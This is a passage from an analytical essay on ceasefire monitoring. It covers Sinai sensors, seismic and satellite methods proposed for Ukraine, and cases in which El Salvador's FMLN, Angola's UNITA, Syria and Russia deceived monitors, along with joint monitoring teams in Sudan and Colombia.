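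American aircraft photographed the area every seven to ten days. Egypt, Israel or the UN could ask for an earlier flight, and the agreement promised all three the results. But American experts interpreted the photographs, and Vannoni writes that the United States filtered the information before passing it on, so Egypt and Israel had to trust that it had left out nothing important. The ground sensors required less trust because they were old, unclassified models that sent their signals by unencrypted radio.

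### Why the sensors survived

Either army could easily have disabled the sensors, which had no tamper alarms. Bedouin repeatedly stole the batteries from the one camera watching the western end of the Giddi pass. Operators told Vannoni that both armies deliberately tested the system, but the tests seem to have been small violations to see whether the Americans would notice and report them fairly.

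The terrain and the separation of the armies helped. The passes are only about 120 metres wide in places, with steep sides, so a tank column could hardly avoid the sensors. The buffer zone kept both armies away from them, whereas the SMM's cameras stood among soldiers who were shooting at each other every night. The rule was also simple, because any armed force in the passes other than the UN's was a violation. A night without detections was therefore strong evidence that no attack was coming through the passes. If the system would have missed a tank column 2% of the time, such a night would lower the estimated chance of an attack there from 50% to about 2%. The real miss rate is unknown because no column ever came.

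Both states also wanted the agreement kept. Egypt was recovering territory and moving from Soviet to American support, and Israel was getting early warning of an attack. Neither could expel the Americans alone, since the United States had promised to leave on request only if both asked. This was an improvement on 1967, when Egypt ordered an earlier UN force out of the Sinai shortly before war broke out. In July 1979 the Soviet Union vetoed renewal of the UN force in the buffer zone, much as Russia later ended the SMM. Egypt and Israel asked the Americans to stay and take over inspections.

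People who saw the mission at work disagreed about how much its sensors mattered. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) that the mission had met its terms. But in a passage Vannoni quotes, the auditors ranked its surveillance and reporting below the mere presence of Americans. Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN troops, thought the system added very little security and noted that Israel's own equipment nearby was far more advanced. Vannoni replies that simple equipment was easier for both sides to understand and trust, and that the Israeli station had no view of the Mitla pass.

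Vannoni makes the stronger case about equipment, but the auditors were probably right about what kept the peace. The sensors were safe because neither state wanted to attack. They still helped two nervous armies avoid mistakes. Early on, Israeli small-arms practice and Egyptian construction blasting each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, and the Americans quickly explained what had happened. Vannoni's larger claim, that monitoring contributed greatly to the 1979 peace treaty, is harder to test because both states had other strong reasons to sign.

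### Locating explosions from a distance

A shell shakes the ground as well as the air. The ground waves travel at up to eight kilometres a second and the sound at about a third of a kilometre a second. Both can carry for hundreds of kilometres, the sound mainly as infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025) proposes using these signals to monitor a future ceasefire in Ukraine.

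Analysts need several instruments to locate an explosion, each of which records it at a slightly different moment. A computer tries many possible places and times. For each one, it works out when the ground waves should have reached every instrument, shifts the recordings to match and adds them together. The signals line up and their sum peaks only near the true place and time. If the instruments also pick up the sound, the delay between the ground waves and the sound gives a check on the distance. From 100 kilometres away, the ground waves arrive in under 20 seconds and the sound after almost five minutes.

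The Norwegian research institute NORSAR, where Dando and Egeland work, tried this with 24 seismometers near Malyn, north-west of Kyiv, which belong to the network that monitors compliance with the nuclear test ban treaty. From 24 February to 3 November 2022, the system located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometres, about five a day. For about 30 per cent of them, the instruments also registered infrasound. The results agreed well with a public map of reported attacks and included many explosions that the media had not reported. Nobody has a complete list of explosions, so the results cannot show what share the system caught. Staff also had to screen the results by hand because quarries set off explosions too.

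The system can't detect gunfire, and around Malyn it generally missed hand grenades and light mortars. Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, explain that detecting weaker attacks requires instruments much closer to the source. The south and east of Ukraine have too few, so a mission would have to install more. Even a dense network would not detect a howitzer that had moved to the front but not yet fired, so seismic monitoring is better suited to checking a ban on shelling than a withdrawal of guns. Fibre-optic cables that sense vibration could register vehicles or even footsteps around a weapons depot, but the technique is still new.

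It also provides little evidence of who was responsible. The instruments show where a shell exploded, which is usually not where someone fired it. An explosion in a Ukrainian-held town would point to Russia, but could also come from a mine, an accident in an ammunition store or an attack that one side staged to blame the other. Seismic records helped to show that explosions had damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 and the Kakhovka dam in 2023, but not who had caused them. Dando and colleagues would add video, satellite images and ballistic analysis, which works back from a crater or a trajectory to the gun.

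A good seismometer costs about $20,000 and can sit in a basement or bunker far behind the front, out of soldiers' reach. The government that controls the territory can still reach it, and states under the test-ban treaty have been accused of closing stations for "maintenance" to hide weapons experiments. Dando and colleagues argue that a ceasefire instead gives governments a reason to keep their stations running. The stations that would best detect a Russian attack on Ukraine are in Ukraine, which would want the evidence, and the same applies to Russia if Ukraine attacks.

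This argument works well for attacks across the line, and it is stronger because Ukraine's own data centre runs the Malyn instruments and kept supplying their data during the invasion. It is weaker if the data would help the attacker. A government may not want the exact locations of missile strikes published within minutes, because the other side could use them to correct its aim. A mission could reduce this problem by publishing locations late or only roughly, but it would lose some of the value of early warning.

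### Satellites and the people who supply the pictures

Although soldiers at the front cannot shoot at a satellite, they can hide from it because it passes at predictable times and takes snapshots. Dando and colleagues report that the parties in Ukraine were suspected of saving some activities for when the SMM's satellites were not overhead. Timing activities this way has become harder now that there are many more satellites. Some companies can photograph a requested spot within minutes or hours, according to *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) for the American research organisation RAND. A party can work out when a satellite will pass, but it cannot easily learn which pictures the monitors have ordered. That gives monitors the advantage that inspection theory predicts when a party cannot tell whether an inspection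 has taken place.

Cloud blocks ordinary satellite cameras. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but their images cost more and take longer to produce. In the sharpest images long sold commercially, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres, which is enough to pick out a howitzer in the open but not to read its serial number. Satellites that photograph most of the Earth every day produce images with pixels about three metres wide, which can reveal a new camp but not identify a single gun.

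Satellites are thus most useful for detecting large, slow changes. In February 2022 commercial images showed Russian forces massing on three sides of Ukraine, including in places the SMM had no right to visit. Archived images could also supply the kind of baseline the Americans lacked at Suez in 1970.

A small mission could not search all these images by eye, so it would need software. Even a small error rate matters when violations are rare. Suppose a program examines 10,000 vehicles a day, of which ten are forbidden howitzers. If it finds 90% of the howitzers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it will raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Charap and colleagues warn that staff who receive too many false alarms may ignore them, or make the program less sensitive and so miss real violations. They recommend that monitors stage apparent violations to test whether the system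 detects them. The Americans in the Sinai did something similar by sending people and vehicles through their own sensor fields.

A mission without its own satellites depends on whoever supplies the images. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme, and restored it within about a week. A supplier could likewise cut off a monitoring mission, or withhold only the images that embarrassed an ally, which would be harder to notice. Buying images from companies in several countries would reduce this risk, and outsiders could obtain and check the same images.

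### RAND's design for the Ukrainian front

A mission in Ukraine would have to watch a line far longer than two desert passes. In 2025, Charap and colleagues put it at about 3,300 kilometres, including the front and Ukraine's northern borders. Covering it with as many peacekeepers per kilometre as the UN first sent to Cyprus would take about 220,000 people, and the rate set for Lebanon in 2006 would require more than 400,000. Charap and colleagues concede that these figures may be far too high, but no plausible mission could cover the line with people alone. They propose a different mix of sensors for each kind of terrain.

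| Part of the line | Main sensors | Chief purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Northern forests and marshes | Tethered balloons with cameras; satellites | Spotting troops as they gather |
| Open steppe | Long- and short-range drones; radar on balloons | Watching day and night, including over minefields |
| Towns | Fixed cameras; acoustic sensors; balloons | Constant watch without drones over people's homes |
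| Dnipro river | Buoys with cameras and radar; drones; balloons | Marking the boundary and detecting crossings |
| Black Sea coast | Balloons; buoys; uncrewed boats | Watching ships near the shore and farther out |

One sensor's readings would show where to send another. For example, a balloon can stay up for long periods and detect movement over a wide area, and a drone can then fly over for a closer look. Some balloons would carry counter-battery radar, which tracks a shell in flight and calculates where it came from. This would provide the information about the gun that seismometers don't. The SMM never used such radar because soldiers might have mistaken its signals for the enemy's and fired on the crew, but these balloons would have no crew. A central office would combine all the data.

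Grand-Clément's UN study, *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, also recommends layering sensors so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. The gain depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. Two sensors that each detect half of all violations will together detect three-quarters if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing when the same fog or jammer blinds both. A seismometer in a bunker would usefully complement a camera for this reason, yet Charap and colleagues mention infrasound only as an option and do not assign it to any part of the line.

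Most of the equipment they do recommend would be within range of both armies. They expect to lose drones, and they accept that gunfire or storms could bring down balloons, though a crew might replace one within a day. Like Kemp, they want the agreement to treat interference as a violation, and they would add penalties. The mission would place buoys close enough together to record attacks on one another. It would also tell both sides in advance about flights by its larger drones, so that neither could claim to have jammed one by mistake. This notice would also let a party know when to hide its guns, so the study recommends flying as continuously as possible, which leaves few gaps to exploit but costs more.

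Charap and colleagues see the sensors as a way to give a neutral mission its own evidence. They do not expect Russia or Ukraine to learn much from the sensors that their own intelligence services don't already know. Like Hug, they accept that the mission's evidence will change little unless violations have consequences. Grand-Clément adds that technology has so far worked better for monitoring than for verification.

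## How monitored parties have deceived observers

A party that admits monitors and leaves their cameras alone can still control what they find. Monitors who meet a closed road know they have missed something, but monitors who are successfully deceived wrongly find compliance, and other people then act on that finding. Parties have exploited monitors' reliance on declared figures, their crude counts, the notice they had to give before visits and the wording of their mandates.

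### Hidden weapons in El Salvador

El Salvador's civil war ended in January 1992 with an agreement between the government and the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of five guerrilla groups with about 8,000 fighters. The fighters gathered in 15 areas and gave the UN mission, ONUSAL, a list of their weapons. ONUSAL's observers, at most 368 of them, locked the weapons in stores with two keys, one for the UN and one for the local commander, and later supervised their destruction (Wrobel and Gaspar de Oliverra, *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, 1997). On 15 December 1992 ONUSAL certified that the FMLN had disarmed.

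On 23 May 1993 a hidden arms store blew up at a car repair shop in Managua, Nicaragua. Documents found with the weapons linked them to one of the five groups, the Popular Liberation Forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Cache Called Peril to Latin Accords* (1993). The group's candidate for vice-president of El Salvador first dismissed the link as speculation, but within days a joint investigation by the Nicaraguan authorities, ONUSAL and a Salvadoran peace commission confirmed it (Serrano, *Repercussions of the Managua Arms Cache*, 1993). A rival group in the alliance called the culprits liars, then in June handed over two to three tons of its own ammunition and explosives. All five groups eventually disclosed caches, 114 in total, in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Honduras.

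The head of the UN mission said the FMLN had surrendered only about 70 per cent of its weapons by the December deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Says Salvadoran Rebels Have Given Up Their Weapons*. Itemised figures from Wrobel and Gaspar de Oliverra show that the hidden share varied widely by type of weapon.

| Item | Surrendered before the explosion | Surrendered or found after it | Share that came after |
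|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and other individual arms | 7,145 | 2,706 | 27% |
| Support weapons | 360 | 19 | 5% |
| Surface-to-air missiles | 54 | 20 | 27% |
| Rounds of ammunition | 382,971 | 3,649,635 | 91% |
| Explosives (kg) | 687 | 4,420 | 87% |

The December figures already looked odd. The FMLN had handed in 5,929 individual weapons, but ONUSAL eventually demobilised 8,430 FMLN members. The gap might be innocent, since some members were disabled and others may never have carried a rifle. It is harder to explain why an army that had fought for eleven years handed in only about 28 rounds per weapon, roughly one magazine each.

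Senior observers knew that the first list was incomplete. They accepted it because the arrangement rested on trust, and because the FMLN could not register as a political party until the UN had confirmed the destruction of the listed weapons. The chief military observer, the Spanish general Víctor Suanzes Pardo, later said that the second list was close to his original estimate. Hindsight may have affected his recollection. But if he had such an estimate in 1992, ONUSAL could have certified that the listed weapons were gone and added that it thought the list was incomplete. The SMM later did something similar when it reported weapons that it "could not verify" as withdrawn.

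The FMLN had kept the weapons as a bargaining counter in case the government broke its promises, many of which it was late in keeping. The ceasefire held throughout, so the caches were better evidence of mistrust than of a plan to resume the war. In August 1993 ONUSAL certified the disarmament a second time, again using lists from the FMLN. The head of the mission could say only that he was hopeful the disarmament was complete this time.

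### Boys with broken weapons in Angola

The Angolan rebel movement UNITA could send the UN other people in place of its soldiers, so it did not need to hide every soldier. It signed a peace agreement with the government in 1991, but both sides evidently kept secret armies, according to Human Rights Watch's *The United Nations*. That agreement collapsed after the 1992 elections. In the Lusaka Protocol of November 1994, UNITA again promised to send its troops to UN camps and give up its weapons. The UN had sent 350 military observers under the first agreement, and this time it authorised up to 7,000 soldiers to oversee the process.

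The first camp began taking in UNITA soldiers on 20 November 1995. By 1 December only 363 had reported, and many were boys with weapons that did not work (Refworld, *Between War and Peace*). The totals later rose, but about 27,000 of those who entered the camps, or a third, deserted or were "temporarily absent" (Refworld, *Angola*). UN figures cited by Human Rights Watch (1998) put the number of under-18s in the camps at 7,600, and a high proportion of the rest were not regular UNITA troops. The Inter Press Service concluded that UNITA had retired only elderly or young soldiers and handed in largely unusable weapons, while keeping some 30,000 troops ready to fight.

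If monitors only count heads, a party can send boys with rusty rifles in place of trained commandos. Monitors can make this substitution harder by test-firing the weapons, recording ages and asking for whole units with their officers and heavy equipment. In Angola, the warning signs were visible within two weeks of the first camp opening, so more sophisticated inspection would probably have added little.

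UNITA also changed its count of the troops it had outside the camps. In July 1997 it told the UN that 2,963 were left. In September, under pressure, it raised the figure to 6,052, while the defence minister put it at 35,000. The minister had an obvious reason to give a high number, but the later estimate of 30,000 was much closer to his figure than to UNITA's. That estimate may have drawn partly on government sources. The government also broke its commitments, on a smaller scale, when it sent out 424 rapid-reaction police without telling the UN.

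On 6 March 1998 UNITA declared its "complete demilitarisation". The Mail & Guardian's *Unita finally disarms* (1998) reported this as the end of a tortuous process. The government responded by making UNITA a legal party and appointing UNITA's nominees as governors, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Lusaka Peace Process*. Later that month, a UN bulletin reproduced in Development Workshop Angola's *UN UCAH Humanitarian Assistance in Angola* (1998) announced that the demobilisation of UNITA's soldiers was complete. In June the UN's special representative, citing the commander of the UN force, said that large numbers of UNITA troops remained in several provinces, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Unita still has an army* (1998). Angola was back at war by the end of the year.

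### Quiet visits in Nagorno-Karabakh

After a ceasefire in 1994, Armenian and Azerbaijani forces faced each other in trenches around Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both claimed. A six-person OSCE team, led for most of the time by the Polish diplomat Andrzej Kasprzyk, monitored the front. About twice a month, the monitors visited a stretch of the line for a few hours. They told both sides where and when they were coming because they needed guarantees that nobody would shoot at them.

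The shooting usually stopped for the visit, and the team usually reported no violations. On other days each defence ministry accused the other of dozens or hundreds. Two visits of four hours each cover about 1 per cent of a month, so even surprise visits would have missed most of the shooting. With notice, either side could hold its fire for a few hours, so a quiet visit was almost no evidence of compliance.

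Nobody deceived Kasprzyk's team, which had asked for the pause in firing. But readers elsewhere could take "no violations" to mean that the front was normally quiet. If the guns along a sector fell silent at an agreed hour, that showed commanders had control of their men, which made it harder for them to blame the next night's shooting on undisciplined soldiers.

After four days of heavy fighting in April 2016, the Armenian and Azerbaijani presidents agreed to expand the monitoring team and create a way to investigate ceasefire violations. Neither change took effect before full-scale war broke out in September 2020.

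### Prisoners and soldiers out of sight in Syria

The Syrian authorities seem to have prepared for the arrival of Arab League monitors by moving people. On 19 December 2011, nine months into an uprising, the government signed an agreement with the League to withdraw its forces from residential areas, release detainees and let the monitors into prisons. The foreign minister said the monitors could not enter certain "sensitive" military sites.

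A security officer in Homs told Human Rights Watch that on 21 and 22 December guards moved about 400 to 600 detainees out of the facility where he worked. His superiors had told him to pick out the important detainees. Colleagues who travelled with the detainees said the group was going to a missile factory outside the city, which the government could call a military site. A detainee described an earlier night-time transfer of about 150 people from a Military Security prison in Homs. Two residents separately reported heavily guarded trucks leaving prisons and buses entering army barracks.

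Four witnesses with different views of the same operation make a strong case that the transfers took place. The evidence for the destination is weaker, since the officer learned of it second-hand and neither resident saw who was inside the vehicles. The timing, two or three days after the signature, supports but does not prove the suspicion that the authorities wanted to hide the prisoners.

The officer also said that the government was issuing police identity cards to soldiers. Human Rights Watch obtained what appeared to be a Defence Ministry order moving personnel to the ministry in charge of the police and posting them where the army was already deployed. Monitors who checked only uniforms and papers would have recorded an army withdrawal, even though the same armed men were still on the streets.

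The evidence for claims about disguised vehicles is weaker. Activists said that the army had painted some of its vehicles blue to look like police vehicles and that officials had changed street signs to confuse the monitors, according to Newser's summary of a Reuters report. Videos showed armoured vehicles behind banks of earth, but VOA's *Syrian Activists* reported that nobody could verify the videos because Syria kept out most foreign journalists. The government rejected American accusations that it was breaking the agreement.

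The head of the mission, the Sudanese general Mohammed al-Dabi, reported in January 2012 that the army had withdrawn its heavy weapons from the cities. The League suspended the mission at the end of that month as the violence worsened. Its monitors had worked under government protection, so the government knew well in advance where they were going. Human Rights Watch's *Arab League* quotes a resident of the Damascus district of al-Midan who said security forces had fired on demonstrators there only hours before the monitors visited.

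### Russia's denial that it was a party in Donbas

In eastern Ukraine, Russia deceived observers about who was fighting. Friedrich and Mackiewicz explain that Russia claimed the armed groups in Donetsk and Luhansk were solely responsible for their side of the war. A Russian ambassador signed the Minsk agreements, but Russia presented itself as a mediator in a Ukrainian civil war. As long as others accepted this, the duties under the ceasefire fell on Ukraine and on groups that no other government recognised. Russia could accuse Ukraine of breaking its promises and still step up the fighting when it chose.

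The SMM's monitors could record a weapon, a vehicle, a badge or a statement, but they could not see who gave the orders. In May 2015 Ukrainian forces captured two men near Shchastia, and the monitors interviewed them in hospital. Both said they belonged to a unit of the Russian armed forces and had been on a reconnaissance mission. The SMM published their statements and drew no conclusion. Russia's defence ministry said the men had already left the army.

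In a 2018 interview, Hug, then the mission's deputy head, listed similar observations, including convoys crossing the border at night on dirt roads, electronic warfare equipment, prisoners who said they were serving Russian soldiers, and men in jackets with Russian insignia, though he added that anyone could buy such a jacket. Each observation had another possible explanation, but together they were much stronger evidence that Russian forces were fighting. If four independent observations are each three times as likely when Russian forces are fighting as when they are not, they multiply the odds by 81 and raise a belief of 50% to about 99%. The real observations were not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, though still high.

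The mission could publish the items but could not state the conclusion they supported. SCEEUS attributes this to the OSCE itself, whose members, including Russia, could not agree to call the fighting a war between two member states. In January 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian military personnel had been in eastern Ukraine since April 2014, and in large numbers by that August at the latest. Most Western governments already knew this before the ruling. Russia's denial worked mainly by keeping its military presence out of the documents that assigned responsibilities, and less by persuading people.

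### Pressure on the mission itself

There are few well-documented cases of a monitored party compromising a mission from inside. Russian citizens served as monitors throughout the SMM, and SCEEUS reports that some were suspected of espionage, but it describes no proven case. At the end of 2016, the OSCE confirmed that hackers had broken into its computer network. There is no public evidence that anyone used the stolen material to evade a patrol.

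Angola is a plainer example of pressure, in this case over what the UN mission told the public. The government refused to let the UN run its own radio station and gave it time on state channels instead. In October 1998 the government cut that time from three hours a day to two, reportedly because the UN had broadcast an interview in which a UN regional commander criticised the Angolan army. It cut another hour in February 1999.

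### How the deceptions came to light

The delay before discovery ranged from days to years, and it depended mostly on who had seen the hidden thing.

| Deception | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| FMLN arms caches | An explosion, then the FMLN's own disclosures | Five months after the UN certified disarmament |
| UNITA's reserve army | Government complaints, recruits who were plainly unfit, then the UN's own commander | Days for the first signs; three months from the final declaration to the commander's report |
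| Detainees moved in Syria | A security officer, a detainee and residents | About a week |
| Russian forces in Donbas | Captured soldiers, drone footage, finally a court | About a year until the monitors' hospital interviews; almost nine until the ruling |

Insiders were the fastest source on deception because they had taken part in it, but their testimony had limits. Eugénio Manuvakola, who had signed the Lusaka Protocol for UNITA, fled to the government side in August 1997 and said that UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, had thought the protocol a mistake from the start. This was useful evidence of Savimbi's intent, but UNITA had held Manuvakola under guard since February 1995, so he could hardly have inspected its reserves. He also now depended on the government for protection.

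A monitored party's opponents were biased but often well informed. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, the Angolan government complained that most of the first arrivals in the camps were children with non-working weapons. The UN's later count of under-age soldiers partly supported this complaint. Outside intelligence mattered more where men and supplies bypassed the monitors' checkpoints, as they did in Laos and probably in Korea.

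The monitors were less deceived than the table suggests. ONUSAL's senior officers doubted the FMLN's list, and anyone at the first Angolan camp could see that the boys were not UNITA's best troops. In both countries, an official finding of compliance opened the way to the next political step, the legalisation of a former rebel movement, and officials were reluctant to delay it. Better detection would not have removed this reluctance. If the monitors had reported what they counted separately from what they suspected, the political process might have gone ahead without their vouching for a list they did not believe.

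The explosion in Managua revealed only one store. UN Peacekeeping calls the explosion accidental, while Serrano mentions that some people thought otherwise. The other caches came to light because the documents, the investigation and the threat to the FMLN's legal status made further denial riskier, and because five rival groups could no longer rely on one another to keep quiet.

### The deceptions nobody found

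If the repair shop had not exploded, El Salvador might now count as a case of complete disarmament. The peace held, the FMLN contested the 1994 elections, and the rifles could have stayed hidden and unused. When a party hides weapons, never uses them and has no accident, the record looks the same as if it had hidden none.

Known deceptions are therefore a poor sample. They include too many that ended in renewed war, as in Angola, because fighting exposes hidden armies. They also include too many by parties with talkative insiders, internal rivals or a hostile neighbour. Clumsiness may be why these deceptions were discovered, so someone who studied only these cases might wrongly conclude that most deceptions are clumsy and come out within months. The cases also can't show how often monitored parties cheat, because nobody knows how many deceptions went undetected.

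The sample is also skewed against monitors because it tends to omit deceptions they caught quickly. For example, when the SMM returned to a depot and found howitzers missing, it recorded a violation, and the episode never became famous. Some accusations in the record may also be false. If Syria's blue vehicles did belong to the police, counting them as a trick would exaggerate how much deception there was.

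Monitors can sometimes estimate what they have missed by comparing two independent searches, as biologists do when they count fish by marking and releasing one catch and then fishing again. Suppose patrols find ten hidden guns in an area, drones also find ten, and only two guns appear on both lists. The drones found a fifth of the patrols' guns. If they also found a fifth of all the hidden guns, there are about 50, and the two searches together have found 18. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy targets, and it leaves out any gun that neither could find, such as one in a locked cellar or across a border.

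## Joint teams and using one party's knowledge of the other

A newly arrived ceasefire monitor knows little about either army, but each army has usually spent years studying the other. Each army's scouts know the enemy's roads and depots, and it often has informers across the line. If each side also gains by exposing the other's violations, a weak monitor can leave much of the searching to the two armies and use its few patrols to check their allegations.

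Suppose a party has hidden a gun in one of a hundred villages, and a patrol that goes to the right village finds it 60% of the time. A monitor that visits five villages at random has a 3% chance of finding the gun. If the other side names the village, a single visit has a 60% chance. The other side's silence is also evidence. If the other side notices 80% of violations, always complains about those and never invents any, a week without complaints lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 50% to 17%. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried a similar arrangement, called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

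Buchanan and colleagues argue that taking part in monitoring may also make the parties more willing to accept the findings. But they warn that parties left to themselves prefer monitoring that covers only certain military acts and leaves out matters such as the protection of civilians. An outsider is therefore useful for raising subjects both armies would rather avoid, as well as for settling their disputes.

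### From complaint to ruling

In January 2002 the Sudanese government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), a rebel movement based mainly in the south, agreed on a ceasefire in the Nuba Mountains in central Sudan. The *Nuba Mountains Ceasefire Agreement on Sudan* (2002, PA-X Peace Agreements Database) sets out a full procedure for handling complaints.

A local commission would send two observers to the spot, one from each side. Officers of the two armies chaired this commission in alternate months. If it could not settle a dispute, the case went to one of five sector commissions, each with two co-chairs, one officer from each army. Cases that remained unsettled went to a central commission with three members from each side, a neutral chairman and two vice-chairmen appointed by outside countries. It was to seek consensus, but the chairman had the deciding vote in a deadlock. A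 small group of international monitors, initially 10 to 15, could also investigate anywhere in the region, accompanied by joint observers.

Besides saving the monitor work, a joint visit lets an officer from the accused army explain why a truck is where it is, and an officer from the other army judge whether the explanation is plausible. Because both officers visited the same place at the same time, neither side can later reply, as Egypt did at Suez, that it went to the spot and found nothing. If the two still disagree, they can write down what they disagree about. A dispute over whether an army has advanced may then narrow to a dispute over the age of one trench, which a third person can examine.

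The chairman's vote prevents the kind of deadlock that stopped the four-nation commission in Korea from reporting on the jets at Uiju. It probably helps even when the chairman never uses it, because a party that expects to lose the vote has a reason to concede.

Both armies also had to tell the commission the strength, weapons and positions of their forces, and the commission was to verify the positions and strength within 30 days. It promised to keep the information strictly confidential. But officers from both armies served on the commission, so each side could presumably compare the other's declaration with what its own scouts had seen.

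### The Nuba Mountains, 2002 to 2005

The Joint Military Commission, also known as the Joint Monitoring Mission, had about 70 members, drawn equally from the government, the rebels and foreign countries. This figure comes from *Evaluation of the Conflict Prevention Pools* (Brusset 2004), a study for the British government, which helped pay for the mission. By autumn 2003 the commission had received about 250 complaints and followed up all of them. It classed about a third as ceasefire incidents, and the members from both sides agreed in each of those cases.

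These findings are strong evidence, because a party seldom admits to a violation it did not commit. The other two-thirds are harder to interpret. Many complaints had little to do with the ceasefire, but a consensus rule could also have blocked true complaints that the accused side refused to admit. Brusset took the figures from the commission's reports and did not interview the government or the SPLM.

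Other evidence suggests that the ceasefire worked. Aid agencies in Khartoum agreed that people in the region were more at ease. In July 2004 the commission's Norwegian chairman, Jan Erik Wilhelmsen, told VOA that some 200,000 people had returned home and new markets were opening. Wilhelmsen was judging his own mission, but a false claim about the markets would have been easy to disprove.

The commission also survived serious quarrels. In October 2003 a landmine killed eight people in rebel-held Kauda, and the rebels blamed the government. The government responded by withdrawing its members from the commission, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Government withdraws from monitoring mission in Sudan* (2003). The following April, the commission, which included army representatives, held the Sudanese army responsible for ten violations since mid-January. It then suspended monitoring around the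 town of Dilling because the army kept denying it access, as the Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese army violates ceasefire in Nuba Mountains, monitoring commission halts work* (2004) reports. A joint body could thus blame one of its own members, but it was no better able than the SMM to overcome a denial of access.

The commission handed over to a UN mission in June 2005. War returned to the Nuba Mountains in 2011, with more violence than before, according to *Du succès du cessez-le-feu à l'échec de la paix*, a French study of the ceasefire. Brusset had warned that the gains could disappear. He found no sign that the commission had changed the leaders' attitudes. Its joint teams could establish what had happened on a road, but he thought the leaders kept the ceasefire mainly because it mattered to their wider peace talks.

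### A joint team that hardly left its base

In February 2003 the same government and rebel movement agreed to set up a second joint body, the Verification and Monitoring Team for southern Sudan. It had about 25 people, including four from each side. Each investigation needed the approval of Lazaro Sumbeiywo, the Kenyan general mediating the peace talks, who had little time for anything else. By autumn the team had investigated three of 82 requests.

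The government also obstructed the team. Its objections grounded the team from August to October 2003, and it refused visas to two Eritrean members, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Insecurity in South Sudan* (2004). By June 2004 the team had produced one report, while a wholly American team that investigated attacks on civilians had produced more than 40. Including the parties on a team therefore does not guarantee that it will find out more than outsiders would.

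The number of complaints was a poor guide to whether the south was peaceful. The parties submitted 32 allegations in February 2003, 25 in March and 13 in April, but none in July or August, yet the Institute for Security Studies describes widespread breaches by both sides. In the Shilluk Kingdom, on the Nile, government-backed militias burned dozens of villages and drove out some 50,000 people. Part of the monitoring team was in the nearby town of Malakal for much of this time but made no definitive ruling.

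The parties had probably stopped complaining at least partly because complaining achieved nothing. One party's silence is evidence that the other is complying only if the silent party expects somebody to act on a complaint.

The commission's work was easier because the Nuba Mountains were smaller and mattered less militarily than the south. But its observers could also go to the scene of a complaint without waiting for a busy mediator, which must account for some of the difference.

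### Colombia, 2016 to 2017

Colombia's government and the FARC, a guerrilla movement that had fought the state since 1964, declared a definitive ceasefire in August 2016. Government representatives, FARC members and unarmed UN observers monitored it together. The UN Mission in Colombia reported that nine government representatives, nine FARC members and 18 UN observers started work at the headquarters in Bogotá. Eight regional and 26 local offices also had members from all three, according to LSE (2017). Some of the monitors had trained together for a week beforehand. This was sensible because, as Buchanan and colleagues point out, being a soldier or a guerrilla does not make someone a good monitor.

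The first serious test came on 13 November 2016, when soldiers killed two FARC members in Santa Rosa del Sur, in northern Colombia. *Colombia military assassinated FARC guerrillas, breached ceasefire* (Levesque, 2016) gives three conflicting accounts. The military said the two had died in combat during a criminal operation, the FARC said they had been on their way to an assembly area, and villagers said snipers had murdered them.

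The three-party team went to the area and questioned soldiers and FARC members. It also spoke to a third guerrilla, who had survived and entered a government programme for people leaving armed groups. Civil society organisations also sent in a report. The Mecanismo de Monitoreo y Verificación published the ruling 17 days after the shooting, in *Comunicado de prensa Mecanismo Tripartito de Monitoreo y Verificación* (2016). It found that the FARC had broken the rules by moving the three guerrillas without telling anyone, and that the army had broken them by opening fire unprovoked, believing it was fighting the National Liberation Army, another guerrilla group. Both sides accepted responsibility, according to Colombia Reports' *Colombia military, FARC rebels accept joint responsibility for ceasefire breach* (2016).

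The government's representatives had agreed to a finding that contradicted the army's first account, which is good evidence that the soldiers fired first. The evidence for the army's excuse is weaker because it rests largely on what soldiers said they had believed, and because the survivor was by then in the government's care. Bargaining between the two delegations might also have produced a ruling that blames both sides.

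Other rulings make it less likely that bargaining explains the mechanism's work as a whole. The UN Mission in Colombia's *Tripartite Monitoring and Verification Mechanism verifies 12 November incidents* records that the mechanism blamed the FARC alone for killing two people in Nariño, in the south-west, the day before the Santa Rosa shooting. In February 2017 the mechanism published five more rulings, three against the FARC and two against the government, in the UN Mission in Colombia's *Report of the Tripartite Monitoring and Verification Mechanism* (2017). In a sixth case, about a soldier's sexual abuse of a girl, it was still waiting for information from the government. A joint team can stall like this whenever the accused side holds the information the team needs.

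By September 2017 the mechanism had verified 473 incidents, according to United Nations (2017). It ruled that 331 were outside its mandate. It attributed 78 of the other 142 to misunderstandings or poor coordination, and classed 54 as minor violations and ten as serious.

| Joint body | Period | Complaints or requests | Investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuba Mountains | March 2002 to autumn 2003 | about 250 | all | about a third classed as ceasefire incidents |
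| Southern Sudan | February to autumn 2003 | 82 | 3 | one report by June 2004 |
| Colombia | late 2016 to September 2017 | 491 | 473 | 142 breaches, ten of them serious |

Much of the success in Colombia came from the parties' wish to comply. The United Nations (2016) admits that the mechanism received too little information from either side in its first months. Army and FARC units separated mainly by talking directly to each other, and trust between them prevented several incidents.

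### Angola and Donbas

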